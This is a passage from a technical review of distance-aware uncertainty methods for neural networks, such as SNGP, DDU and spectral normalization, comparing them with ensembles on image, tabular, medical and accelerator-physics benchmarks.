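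The tables also have only 4 to 21 input columns, while the networks were at least 32 units wide, so the networks did not have to reduce the number of dimensions as most image classifiers do. Reducing it would have ruled out a bi-Lipschitz map. The networks also had at most four residual blocks. The benefit of spectral normalization grew with depth, so Wizgall and colleagues suggest that it may matter more in larger networks, but they did not test this.

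Most of the functions to be learned were smooth, but those built from decision trees jump between constant values. SNGP was also among the top three methods on the decision-tree functions, so its success did not depend on smooth targets. Wizgall and colleagues acknowledge that they could use only small networks as priors, which may favour smoother functions than larger networks would.

### Residual connections and the cost of sensitivity

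On images, residual connections may matter more than spectral normalization. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections, and with full bi-Lipschitz constraints. It tested them with DUE and with NatPN, which is based on feature density. The bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced collapse, mostly through the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks such as digits and CIFAR-10, but had no significant effect on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

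This does not contradict the results for tabular data. Every network in the spectral normalization study by Wizgall and colleagues already had residual connections, and the constraint still increased distance preservation. Residual connections may therefore preserve most of the distance information, with spectral normalization preserving some that would otherwise be lost. Whether this additional preservation helps depends on the data and on how the method estimates uncertainty.

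Preserving more information through bi-Lipschitz constraints can also reduce accuracy, as it did when the researchers trained networks on ordinary digits and tested them on coloured ones. Keeping colour in the features helps a network detect that a red 7 is unusual, but the unexpected colour can also interfere with classifying it as a 7. A classifier that must keep working on slightly different data may therefore do better without this sensitivity.

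Other design choices had large effects on detection. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, pre-training on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised DUE's average AUROC from 0.817 to 0.902. Pre-training on ImageNet teaches the network to recognise a much wider range of objects, so its features may distinguish more kinds of unfamiliar image, even though pre-training does not constrain distances. Training a network to reconstruct its inputs did not prevent collapse, and any benefit on simple tasks did not carry over to CIFAR-100.

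### An upper bound without a lower one

If constraints helped only by preserving distance, limiting how much a network stretches distances should achieve little by itself. *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2024) provides a partial test. Its method multiplies the logits by the density of the input's features, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With two classes, logits of 4 and 0 give a confidence of 98%. If the rescaled density is 0.1, the logits become 0.4 and 0, and the confidence falls to 60%.

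The feature extractor stretches small changes in its input by at most some factor, and a gradient penalty pushes that factor towards 1. Like DUQ's penalty, it sets no lower bound on the stretching. Bui and Liu claim distance awareness only in feature space. They trained on CIFAR-10 with different penalty weights and tested on ordinary and corrupted images.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
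|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 76.1% | 0.153 |
| Density, no penalty | 96.1% | 0.015 | 77.0% | 0.086 |
| Density, weight 0.0001 | 96.0% | 0.010 | 79.2% | 0.060 |
| Density, weight 0.01 | 95.6% | 0.009 | 79.7% | 0.047 |
| Density, weight 1 | 95.0% | 0.015 | 80.0% | 0.039 |

On corrupted images, the density accounted for most of the improvement in calibration, but the penalty improved calibration further. Better accuracy could explain much of the penalty's effect. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so a rise in accuracy lowers the ECE even if confidence stays the same. The smallest penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.2 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 2.6. On tabular data, spectral normalization was also accompanied by large falls in prediction error.

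The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of an upper bound. The network had residual connections, which may have kept its features sensitive to changes in the input, and Bui and Liu could not verify that its Lipschitz constant was close to 1. They computed an upper bound on the constant of 2.8 million with the penalty and 4.5 million without it, though the true constants may be much smaller. The comparison of penalty weights also covers only accuracy and calibration, so it does not show whether an upper bound alone improves OOD detection.

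### Reading an earlier layer

A network can preserve distance information in its earlier layers and then lose it in its last ones. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* therefore leaves training unchanged and estimates uncertainty from an earlier layer.

To choose the layer, the method divides the variance of the features within classes by their total variance, and treats a ratio below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. Suppose a layer has one feature, with values of 0 and 2 for class A and 10 and 12 for class B. The variance is 1 within each class and 26 overall, so the ratio is 1/26 ≈ 0.04 and the layer counts as collapsed. If the values were −3 and 5 for class A and 7 and 15 for class B, the ratio would be 16/41 ≈ 0.39, so the layer would not count as collapsed. Among the layers above the threshold, the method chooses the one whose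 features classify inputs most accurately when each input is assigned to the nearest class mean. It then compresses that layer's output and fits a new probabilistic model to it. The ratio measures only how varied familiar inputs remain, so it is an indirect sign of whether unfamiliar ones stay separate.

In a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse began earlier, but classes could already be predicted from some layers before that point almost as well as from the final layer. This fits the finding on tabular data that deeper plain networks preserved distance less well.

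The researchers then trained networks on digits and tested them on clothing. A residual network reached an AUROC of 0.99 whether they left it unchanged, added spectral normalization, or used an earlier layer, so the task left almost no room for improvement. Spectral normalization made the network worse at separating ambiguous digits from clear ones, lowering that AUROC from 0.97 to 0.84. On the clothing test, VGG-16, which has no residual connections, improved from 0.93 to 1.00 when they used an earlier layer. A constraint during training is therefore not always necessary, at least for this easy task.

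Calibration did not depend on the constraint either. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.023 for an ordinary wide residual network, 0.022 with spectral normalization and 0.005 with the earlier-layer method. The earlier-layer method lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8%. It also replaced the output layer, so the choice of layer may not explain the better calibration.

Experiments on both tabular and image data show that ordinary training can discard information about unfamiliar inputs and that spectral normalization can retain some of it, but retaining it does not guarantee better uncertainty estimates. The strongest evidence that preserved distance itself causes an improvement comes from tabular experiments with the two Laplace methods, which compute uncertainty directly from the features. For image classifiers, no experiment covered here varied distance preservation while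 holding both accuracy and architecture fixed.

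## Comparisons with ensembles and other detectors

The DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU papers each report that their own method did best among the single networks they tested. Other research groups have since compared these methods with ensembles and simpler detectors, with less favourable results. Some of these groups also tested whether uncertainty estimates reveal a model's mistakes.

### Recognising mistakes on altered images

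*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) trains networks on clean images and tests them on images altered by, for example, noise or motion blur. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier can be right or wrong about it. The paper measures how well each method's uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones. An AUROC of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 85% of the time.

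They used four sets of altered images. Two were corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The third applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network must label every pixel with a class such as road, car or building. The fourth came from a driving simulator. They trained the networks on midday scenes and tested them on scenes with the sun progressively lower, until it was below the horizon, or with increasingly heavy rain.

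The comparison included two methods that fit Gaussians to a network's features, as DDU does, but without a Lipschitz constraint. MIR, an earlier method by Postels and others, trains the network so that a decoder can rebuild the input from its features. DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart (contrastive learning). The comparison also included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off.

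| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | not tested |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
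| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | not tested | not tested |

SNGP was the best of the deterministic methods that Postels and colleagues evaluated, but the ensemble scored higher on all four data sets. On Cityscapes the difference was only 0.002. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy, but the two were effectively tied in the simulator, where SNGP scored 0.853 and softmax entropy scored 0.854.

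DDU did worse than softmax entropy in every test, and slightly worse than chance in the simulator. Each test pooled all the levels of alteration, and networks make more mistakes on heavily altered images, so even a score that only rose with the amount of alteration should have beaten chance.

Softmax entropy performed respectably on average but also failed in some cases. In the darkest simulated scenes, the networks tended to label the whole sky as a building, and the ordinary network was the most confident in this mistake.

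### Why a good detector can misjudge its own errors

An OOD detector can work without any knowledge of the classifier, because whether an image is unfamiliar does not depend on the classifier's answer. Detecting wrong predictions requires information about that answer. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 equally foggy photographs correctly. A detector that gives all 100 the same high score correctly detects the fog, but its score can't be used to tell which 30 labels are wrong.

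Feature density can rank a prediction as more uncertain than one that is more likely to be wrong. In the earlier DDU example, the features of two equally common classes have means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. An input with a feature value of 2 is midway between the means, so the classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong. At −2, the chance of an error is about one in nine million. But the density is 0.027 at −2 and 0.054 at 2, so density ranks the prediction at −2 as more uncertain.

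Postels and colleagues give a similar explanation. Features contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, and all of it affects a density score. They also point out that these methods treat the network's weights as fixed, and so ignore how much the features might change if the network were retrained. SNGP, which did better, derives its uncertainty from its predictions.

DCU shows most clearly that detecting unfamiliar data and detecting mistakes are different abilities. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.992, the highest of any method in the study. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC for detecting its own mistakes was only 0.794. Monte Carlo dropout was worse than DCU at detecting house numbers (0.885) but better at detecting its own mistakes (0.866).

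DDU is a less clear example because it also detected OOD inputs poorly in these experiments. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.663, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979. Postels and colleagues reimplemented every method, and a difference this large suggests that DDU is sensitive to the architecture or the training settings. They also tested only DDU's density score. Mukhoti and colleagues had intended that score for unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy for ambiguous ones, so the test left out the part of DDU better suited to finding mistakes.

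### Whether a stronger constraint helps

If preserving distance improves uncertainty estimates, tightening the constraint should improve them further, up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training networks on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths, then rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees in steps of 20. They measured how well the uncertainty estimates ranked wrong predictions above correct ones, and correlated this measure with the regularization setting.

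The rank correlation was 0.96 for MIR, which has no Lipschitz constraint, and −0.83 for DUQ, whose uncertainty became less useful as the gradient penalty grew. SNGP and DDU share the same constraint but responded to it in opposite ways, with correlations of 0.61 and −0.43. It is unclear which of the two benefited from a stronger constraint, because the setting for both is the bound on each layer's largest singular value, and a smaller bound means a stronger constraint. If the correlations refer to the bound itself, a tighter constraint went with worse estimates for SNGP and better ones for DDU. If they refer to the strength of the constraint, the reverse is true.

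Postels and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean metric is responsible, because pixel distances mean little for images. This fits the earlier example in which brightening a handwritten 1 moves it farther than turning it into a 7. But they did not test another metric, and their result has other possible explanations. The network was a plain stack of three layers with 100 units each. Its first layer had to compress 784 pixel values into 100 numbers, and a plain stack has no residual connections, so spectral normalization could not prevent collapse.

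Rotation also causes errors that no measure of unfamiliarity could detect. An upside-down 6 looks like an ordinary 9, so a distance-aware model should be confident about it, but this confidence counts as a fault in the test.

Their tuning is another hint that tight constraints helped little. They chose each method's setting by its loss on held-out familiar data. For DUQ, the best penalty weight was 0 on both digits and CIFAR-10, so its scores probably come from networks without any gradient penalty. For SNGP and DDU, the best bounds were 6 or 7, far above 1, where the proven lower bound disappears. But held-out loss mainly measures how good predictions are on familiar data. DUQ's developers instead chose the weight that best separated right from wrong predictions, which was 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

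### Newer image benchmarks

Later benchmarks used ImageNet and included stronger competitors. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) compared SNGP with two methods that also give each logit a mean and a variance but don't require a Lipschitz constraint. One was the Laplace method, applied to the last layer of an ordinary network. The other was the heteroscedastic classifier (HET), which trains the network to output the variances directly.

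Their main finding is that replacing softmax as the function that turns logits into probabilities improved calibration on ImageNet for all three methods. The replacement applies a function such as the sigmoid to each logit separately, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The two best-calibrated combinations both used the Laplace method, with expected calibration errors of about 0.010 and 0.011.

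They also tested how well each method separated clean ImageNet photographs from slightly corrupted ones. The three best combinations were two versions of the Laplace method and one of HET, with AUROCs between 0.632 and 0.639. SNGP was not among the leaders in either test. The low scores are unsurprising, because the mildest corruptions barely change an image. The corrupted photographs also still show familiar objects, so this test is weak evidence of how well the methods detect new kinds of object.

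Hofman and colleagues tested that directly in their 2026 benchmark of 23 methods. For ImageNet, the near OOD images showed classes easily confused with the familiar ones or were hand-checked photographs containing no familiar class. The far OOD images showed textures and wild plants and animals. For CIFAR-10, the near images came from CIFAR-100, and the far ones included digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

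They also measured selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer for the inputs where it is most uncertain. The score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged as the share left unanswered rises from none to nearly all. It therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well its uncertainty identifies mistakes. The other columns in the table give AUROCs.

| Method | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
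|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
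| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

SNGP scored below the ordinary network in all six columns. The set-up may explain part of this. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started from weights trained without spectral normalization and fine-tuned them for only 20 epochs, which may be too few for a network to adapt to the constraint. But SNGP also scored lower on CIFAR-10, where they trained the networks from scratch. They mostly used settings from the original papers, including SNGP's bound of 6, so further tuning might have improved SNGP's results.

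SNGP's results also depend on the uncertainty score. Hofman and colleagues drew 100 samples from SNGP's Gaussian process and used entropy to measure how much the predictions differed. When they measured only disagreement about the most likely class, SNGP's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 fell from 0.847 to 0.563, because the samples usually agreed on that class. Liu and colleagues, using other scores, reported an AUROC of 0.960 or more for detecting house numbers, compared with 0.925 in the experiments by Postels and colleagues and 0.884 in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark.

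DDU did much better than SNGP. On CIFAR-10 it nearly matched the ensemble on near OOD images and slightly exceeded it on far ones. Its selective prediction scores, which were poor in 2022, were also slightly above those of the ordinary network. This is probably because Hofman and colleagues used softmax entropy for this task and feature density only for OOD detection, as DDU's developers had intended. These scores therefore do not show that feature density now predicts mistakes better.

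DDU's weak point was near OOD detection on ImageNet, where it scored 0.681, compared with 0.777 for the ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for users who need good results on every task, and DDU for those who also need efficiency. The near OOD result is a reason to be cautious about recommending DDU, since unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones are the most likely to mislead a classifier.

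The last row of the table shows that even the ensemble's results depend on the score. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network assigns. Its score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that a set of class probabilities within these ranges can have. This raised the AUROC for far OOD images on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.952, above DDU's 0.935.

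#### Choosing examples to label

The benchmark also included active learning. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 79.4% accuracy over the rounds of labelling. SNGP averaged 73.9%, DDU 81.4% using density, DUQ 82.4% and the ensemble 84.3%. DUQ came closer to the ensemble here than in OOD detection.

On a table of measurements from images of printed capital letters, SNGP averaged 29% and DUQ 20%, compared with 93% for an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples. A poor choice of examples could hardly cause such a large drop, so both classifiers probably failed to train properly. SNGP performed well on the tabular data of Wizgall and colleagues, but they tuned it and used residual networks to predict a number, whereas Hofman and colleagues used a plain two-layer network to sort inputs into 26 classes.

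### The claim that SNGP matches an ensemble

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) take a more favourable view in their July survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. They write that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in both calibration and OOD detection while using close to the compute of a single forward pass. In their summary table, however, they rate SNGP medium to high on both and reserve the high rating for methods comparable to ensembles. Their cited evidence for SNGP's rating is the 2022 paper by its developers.

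That paper supports the claim only in part. SNGP beat the ensemble at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers but lost at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. In the tests by other groups, the ensemble detected mistakes better than SNGP on all four data sets in 2022 and led it in all six columns of the 2026 benchmark. SNGP did have one clear win, in the OOD tests by Postels and colleagues, where it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.758 for the ensemble, though 0.758 is unusually low for an ensemble on this task.

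Gillis and Trappenberg also point out that networks trained from different random starts tend to reach different solutions, which may give different predictions for an unfamiliar input. SNGP has only one feature extractor, so it cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, however well it preserves distance. The ensemble's lead over SNGP on red and white wines matched for distance is consistent with this explanation. The survey adds that much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes from the extra compute used to train it, and recommends comparing methods at equal compute, which none of the comparisons above did.

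### Detectors without a Lipschitz constraint

Among detectors that use features from an unconstrained network, the Laplace method is the most similar to SNGP. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, it beat SNGP in every column, and on far OOD images for ImageNet it about equalled the ensemble (0.821 and 0.820). On CIFAR-10, however, it detected unfamiliar images slightly worse than the ordinary network did. The comparison with SNGP does not isolate the effect of spectral normalization, because the two methods also differ in their output layers and training.

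MIR and DCU also closely resemble DDU. In the OOD tests by Postels and colleagues, all three fitted Gaussians to the features of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | How it tries to prevent collapse | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | Spectral normalization | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| MIR | Reconstructing the input | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | Contrastive learning | 0.992 | 0.921 |

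DDU's poor result in this study exaggerates the difference, but DCU also scored higher than the 0.979 and 0.913 that DDU's developers reported. Contrastive learning needs much longer training and large batches of images, and it raised accuracy to 94.5%, compared with 88.4% for DDU. DCU's advantage could therefore come from better features in general. Still, DCU's results show that a network can keep the information needed to detect unfamiliar images without a Lipschitz constraint.

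Another approach is to leave training almost unchanged and measure distances more carefully. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) takes 128 features from an early stage of a residual network, which tend to reflect texture, and 512 from the last stage, which reflect the objects shown. The method rescales the features to unit length and computes the Mahalanobis distance to each class. Rescaling keeps only a vector's direction, so (3, 4) and (30, 40), which are 45 units apart, both become (0.6, 0.8). This step alone rules out a lower Lipschitz bound, but Ray includes it because it makes the distances more stable.

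A small network then combines the Mahalanobis distance with the similarity to the nearest class and the entropy of the prediction. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the full method had an average AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.883 for an ensemble of five and 0.897 for a detector based on the nearest training examples in feature space.

However, the lead over the ensemble is not a fair measure of the distance score, because Ray trained the small network on house numbers and random noise, two of the three kinds of unfamiliar image in the test. The test used different house-number images, but the detector had still learned what house numbers look like. The nearest-neighbour result is more informative because that detector scored slightly above the ensemble without a Lipschitz constraint or any training on unfamiliar images.

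In Ray's experiments, adding a loss term that pulls each class's features towards their centre improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small, but it is consistent with feature collapse, in which compressing familiar classes can discard information that a detector needs. Ray did not compare the method with SNGP or DDU.

### Training and running costs

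Most of the savings from using one network come after training. Postels and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer residual network on one graphics processor. The table gives milliseconds per image.

| Method | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |

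SNGP took roughly twice as long to train as an ordinary network but added only about a fifth to the inference time. Postels and colleagues did not time ensembles, but five ordinary networks run one after another would need about 5.7 milliseconds per image for training and 1.8 for inference. By this estimate, an ensemble of five takes 2.3 times as long as SNGP to train and four times as long to run. Monte Carlo dropout, which was often best at identifying mistakes, was the fastest to train and by far the slowest to run.

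These ratios depend heavily on the implementation. Postels and colleagues list the same times for DUE as for DDU, so DUE took about twice as long to train as an ordinary network. DUE's developers had reported an increase of only 3% to 4%.

The savings in training time were larger in the 2026 benchmark, which used newer processors and ensembles of ten models. Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single model on ImageNet and 25 for an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the times were about 30 minutes and 5 hours.

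Methods that sample from a distribution over the logits need extra computation, which grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the full covariance matrix of the logits has a million entries, and the computation needed to prepare it for sampling grows with the cube of the number of classes. Mucsányi and colleagues found that drawing 1,000 samples added about 7% to the time of a forward pass through a 50-layer residual network, and more in smaller networks. Their formulas avoid sampling and need only the mean and variance of each logit. With the Laplace method and a sigmoid output, the formulas also gave better calibration on ImageNet than 1,000 samples did, with an expected calibration error of 0.010 instead of 0.015.

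## Studies in medicine, engineering and language

Benchmarks usually treat any image from another dataset as unfamiliar. In an application, someone has to decide which inputs the model should refuse, and a test is informative only if its unfamiliar inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. Applied studies of SNGP differ widely in which inputs they want the model to refuse and in how realistic their unfamiliar test inputs are.

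### Blood cells and brain tissue

Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, trained classifiers on microscope images of white blood cells and of brain sections with amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits linked to Alzheimer's disease. They compared SNGP with an ordinary 18-layer residual network and with Monte Carlo dropout, using the highest softmax probability as the confidence. Unfamiliar images came from other data sets, some of which showed the same subject from a different source. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

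| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Brain plaques | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.992 |
| Blood cells | Colon tissue | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Brain plaques | Brain plaques, another data set | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
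| Brain plaques | Colon tissue | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
| Brain plaques | Blood cells | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.905 |
| Brain plaques | Heart tissue | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |

SNGP's accuracy on familiar images stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network's. The study didn't compare SNGP with an ensemble. It also didn't test SNGP without spectral normalization, so it can't show which of SNGP's two changes helped.

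Most of the unfamiliar images differ from the training images in obvious ways. A blood smear shows separate cells and a colon section continuous tissue, and the data sets also differ in stain, microscope and laboratory. Meleti and Nirschl acknowledge that several of the comparisons are coarse. They did not try a simple detector based on colour or texture, so SNGP may have reacted to the stain rather than the tissue. Still, the ordinary network did badly on these easy tests and was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells. If someone loaded the wrong slide, SNGP would catch the mistake.

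A more likely problem in a hospital is the right kind of slide from a different laboratory. SNGP distinguished the two sets of blood cells almost perfectly, but scored below chance on the two sets of plaques, which look much more alike. Neither result shows whether SNGP can flag the images it would misclassify, because Meleti and Nirschl do not report the classifiers' accuracy on the second data set of each pair. If the classifiers are also accurate on those data sets, high confidence on the second set of plaques would be justified, and flagging the second set of blood cells would mean rejecting images that the classifier could handle.

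### Lung cancer slides

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRUECAM, a system that uses SNGP to distinguish two types of lung cancer on tissue slides and to pass doubtful cases to a pathologist. Vanderbilt Health, where some of the researchers work, announced the paper's publication in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026.

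The unfamiliar slides came from 631 patients with four other cancers. Zhang and colleagues took them from the same archive as the training slides and adjusted all the images to a common staining, which removes some of the easy clues that a slide is unfamiliar. About 65% of these patients had bladder cancer, whose advanced forms can look very similar to lung cancer.

With Inception-v3, a standard image network, the AUROC was 0.876 for the ordinary version, 0.884 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.898 with SNGP. Zhang and colleagues divided each slide into small tiles, grouped the tiles by their SNGP features and discarded one group, containing two-thirds of the training tiles, that did not clearly belong to either cancer type. A new SNGP classifier trained on the remaining tiles reached 0.949. Discarding tiles improved detection more than SNGP did, although the choice of tiles depended on SNGP's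 features.

Even the best version had to reject 39% of the valid lung cancer cases to catch 99% of the other cancers. Zhang and colleagues tested equal numbers of valid and unfamiliar cases, but a laboratory would probably see far fewer unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 cases were other cancers, the detector would catch 99 of them but also reject 3,861 valid cases, so only 2.5% of the cases it rejected would be other cancers.

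The test did show why OOD detection is needed. TRUECAM uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels chosen to include the correct one at a stated rate, here 95%. Without OOD detection, the actual rate fell to 47.8% when half the patients had other cancers. Neither lung cancer label is correct for those patients, so reaching 95% on the lung cancer patients would give only 47.5% overall.

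TRUECAM also works with foundation models, large networks pre-trained on many tissue images. Spectral normalization then applies only to a small network that combines their features. With two such models, the Gaussian process variance detected other cancers with AUROCs of 0.967 and 0.984, compared with 0.882 and 0.750 for scores based on the class probabilities. With Inception-v3, the class probabilities had worked better than the variance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distances are more informative when the features are better, which is consistent with the benefit of pre-training in earlier experiments.

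The most realistic test used lung cancer slides from a separate research programme. The classifier was less accurate on these slides, but its accuracy rose when Zhang and colleagues excluded those the detector flagged. The detector's score therefore identified slides on which the classifier was less accurate, not just slides from a different source. Zhang and colleagues did not test the system with pathologists handling the flagged slides.

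### When to defer a diabetes prediction

In *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, Xue, Chung and colleagues (2026) apply two thresholds to SNGP's variance. If the variance is below the lower threshold, users can trust the prediction. If it is between the two, someone should review the prediction, and if it is above the upper threshold, the input is treated as outside the model's scope.

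The lower threshold is the one that maximises Youden's index on held-out familiar data. This index is the share of wrong predictions flagged minus the share of correct ones flagged. For example, a threshold that flags 60% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the correct ones has an index of 0.4. The upper threshold is the highest variance on the same held-out data. It therefore depends on a single example, and adding more held-out data can raise it but not lower it.

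Xue and colleagues trained the network on survey data from white non-Hispanic Americans to predict diabetes, then tested it on other racial and ethnic groups. For OOD inputs, they used heart attack data with some artificial features added. The real population change moved the inputs very little, because race was the only one of the 21 underlying features that counted as shifted. They therefore added random noise to both the shifted and the OOD data to increase the distances.

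SNGP's average variance was 0.0085 for familiar patients, 0.0407 for the other racial and ethnic groups and 0.0598 for the OOD data, and the thresholds were 0.010 and 0.034. But the added noise makes these results a poor guide to deployment, because a change of population alone might not raise the variance much, even if the model became less accurate. With the noise, the average for the other groups was above the upper threshold, although the model still classified 83% of these patients correctly. A clinic that applied the rule strictly could deny them a prediction that was usually right.

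Xue and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between SNGP's variance and the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space, compared with 0.27 for an ensemble. SNGP computes its variance from feature distances, so the correlation mainly confirms that the output layer works as designed. In a more informative test on altered handwritten digits, the expected calibration error was 0.270 for an ordinary network, 0.162 for SNGP, 0.110 for an ensemble of ordinary networks and 0.044 for an ensemble of SNGP networks. SNGP and ensembles can therefore complement each other.

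### Particle stability in an accelerator

The dynamic aperture of a particle accelerator is the region of starting conditions from which particles keep circulating for a set number of turns. Finding it requires slow simulations, so El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues trained networks to predict which particles remain stable in *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026). They used about 1.07 million simulated particles from the Large Hadron Collider, each described by 157 features. Their variant of SNGP adds a noise term for each class and learns its variances during training, so they don't have to be tuned by hand.

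The variant classified 96.8% of test particles correctly, compared with 97.0% for DDU and 96.1% for Monte Carlo dropout. The expected calibration errors were 0.019, 0.016 and 0.020, respectively. El-Bachir and colleagues trained each method only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. They lacked the resources to train an ensemble.

El-Bachir and colleagues had no separate set of unfamiliar inputs. They wanted high uncertainty where predictions were likely to be wrong, especially near the boundary between stable and unstable particles. They judged this by inspecting maps of three accelerator configurations, and found SNGP's more sensible than DDU's. This comparison disadvantages DDU, because its feature density is not meant to flag ambiguous inputs.

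The method is intended to direct new simulations to regions where the model is uncertain. The test data suit that use well because they also come from the simulator, but the study did not check whether simulations chosen this way improve the model. The study also provides little evidence about preserving distance, because the network compresses the 157 features to 8 before the Gaussian process, which rules out a bi-Lipschitz map.

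### What distance between texts could mean

Texts have no single natural measure of distance. Edit distance counts the word or character changes needed to turn one text into another. Embedding distance compares the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Feature distance compares the vectors that the model computes for whole texts. It comes closest to measuring difference in meaning, but only to the extent that the model has learned in training to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

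A bound on how a network treats token embeddings does not bound how it treats meaning. For example, if each word in "take two tablets daily" is one token and any two different tokens are 1 unit apart, changing "two" to "ten" moves the text by 1 unit. Adding "please" at the start shifts every later word by one position, so all five positions differ (counting the empty one at the end of the shorter text) and the distance is √5 ≈ 2.2. With a lower bound of L₁ = 0.9 and an upper bound of L₂ = 1.1, the features of the polite version must be at least 2.0 units from the original's, while those of the dangerous version can be at most 1.1 units away.

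Certificates have a further problem with text because tokens occupy isolated points in embedding space. In this example, a certificate with a radius of 0.5 would cover only the original text.

It is also difficult to bound how much a whole transformer stretches the distances between inputs. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed token vectors, and it computes the weights from products of the original vectors. The larger these vectors are, the more a small change in one of them can alter the output, so no single bound on this stretching holds for all inputs.

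Brau and colleagues describe several attempts to give transformers a Lipschitz bound. One replaces the dot products in attention with negative squared distances, but the resulting bound gets looser as the text gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer, including layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales each token's vector and can amplify differences without limit when the values in that vector are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to providing certificates.

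SNGP can be used without bounding the attention layers, as Liu and colleagues did in their chatbot tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection* (2024) considers SNGP for another text classification task, detecting website wording designed to manipulate users.

### Feature distance in language models

A limited search found no studies testing whether spectral normalization, or any other Lipschitz constraint, improves uncertainty estimates in large language models or reward models. But researchers have tested distance-based methods on the features of unconstrained models.

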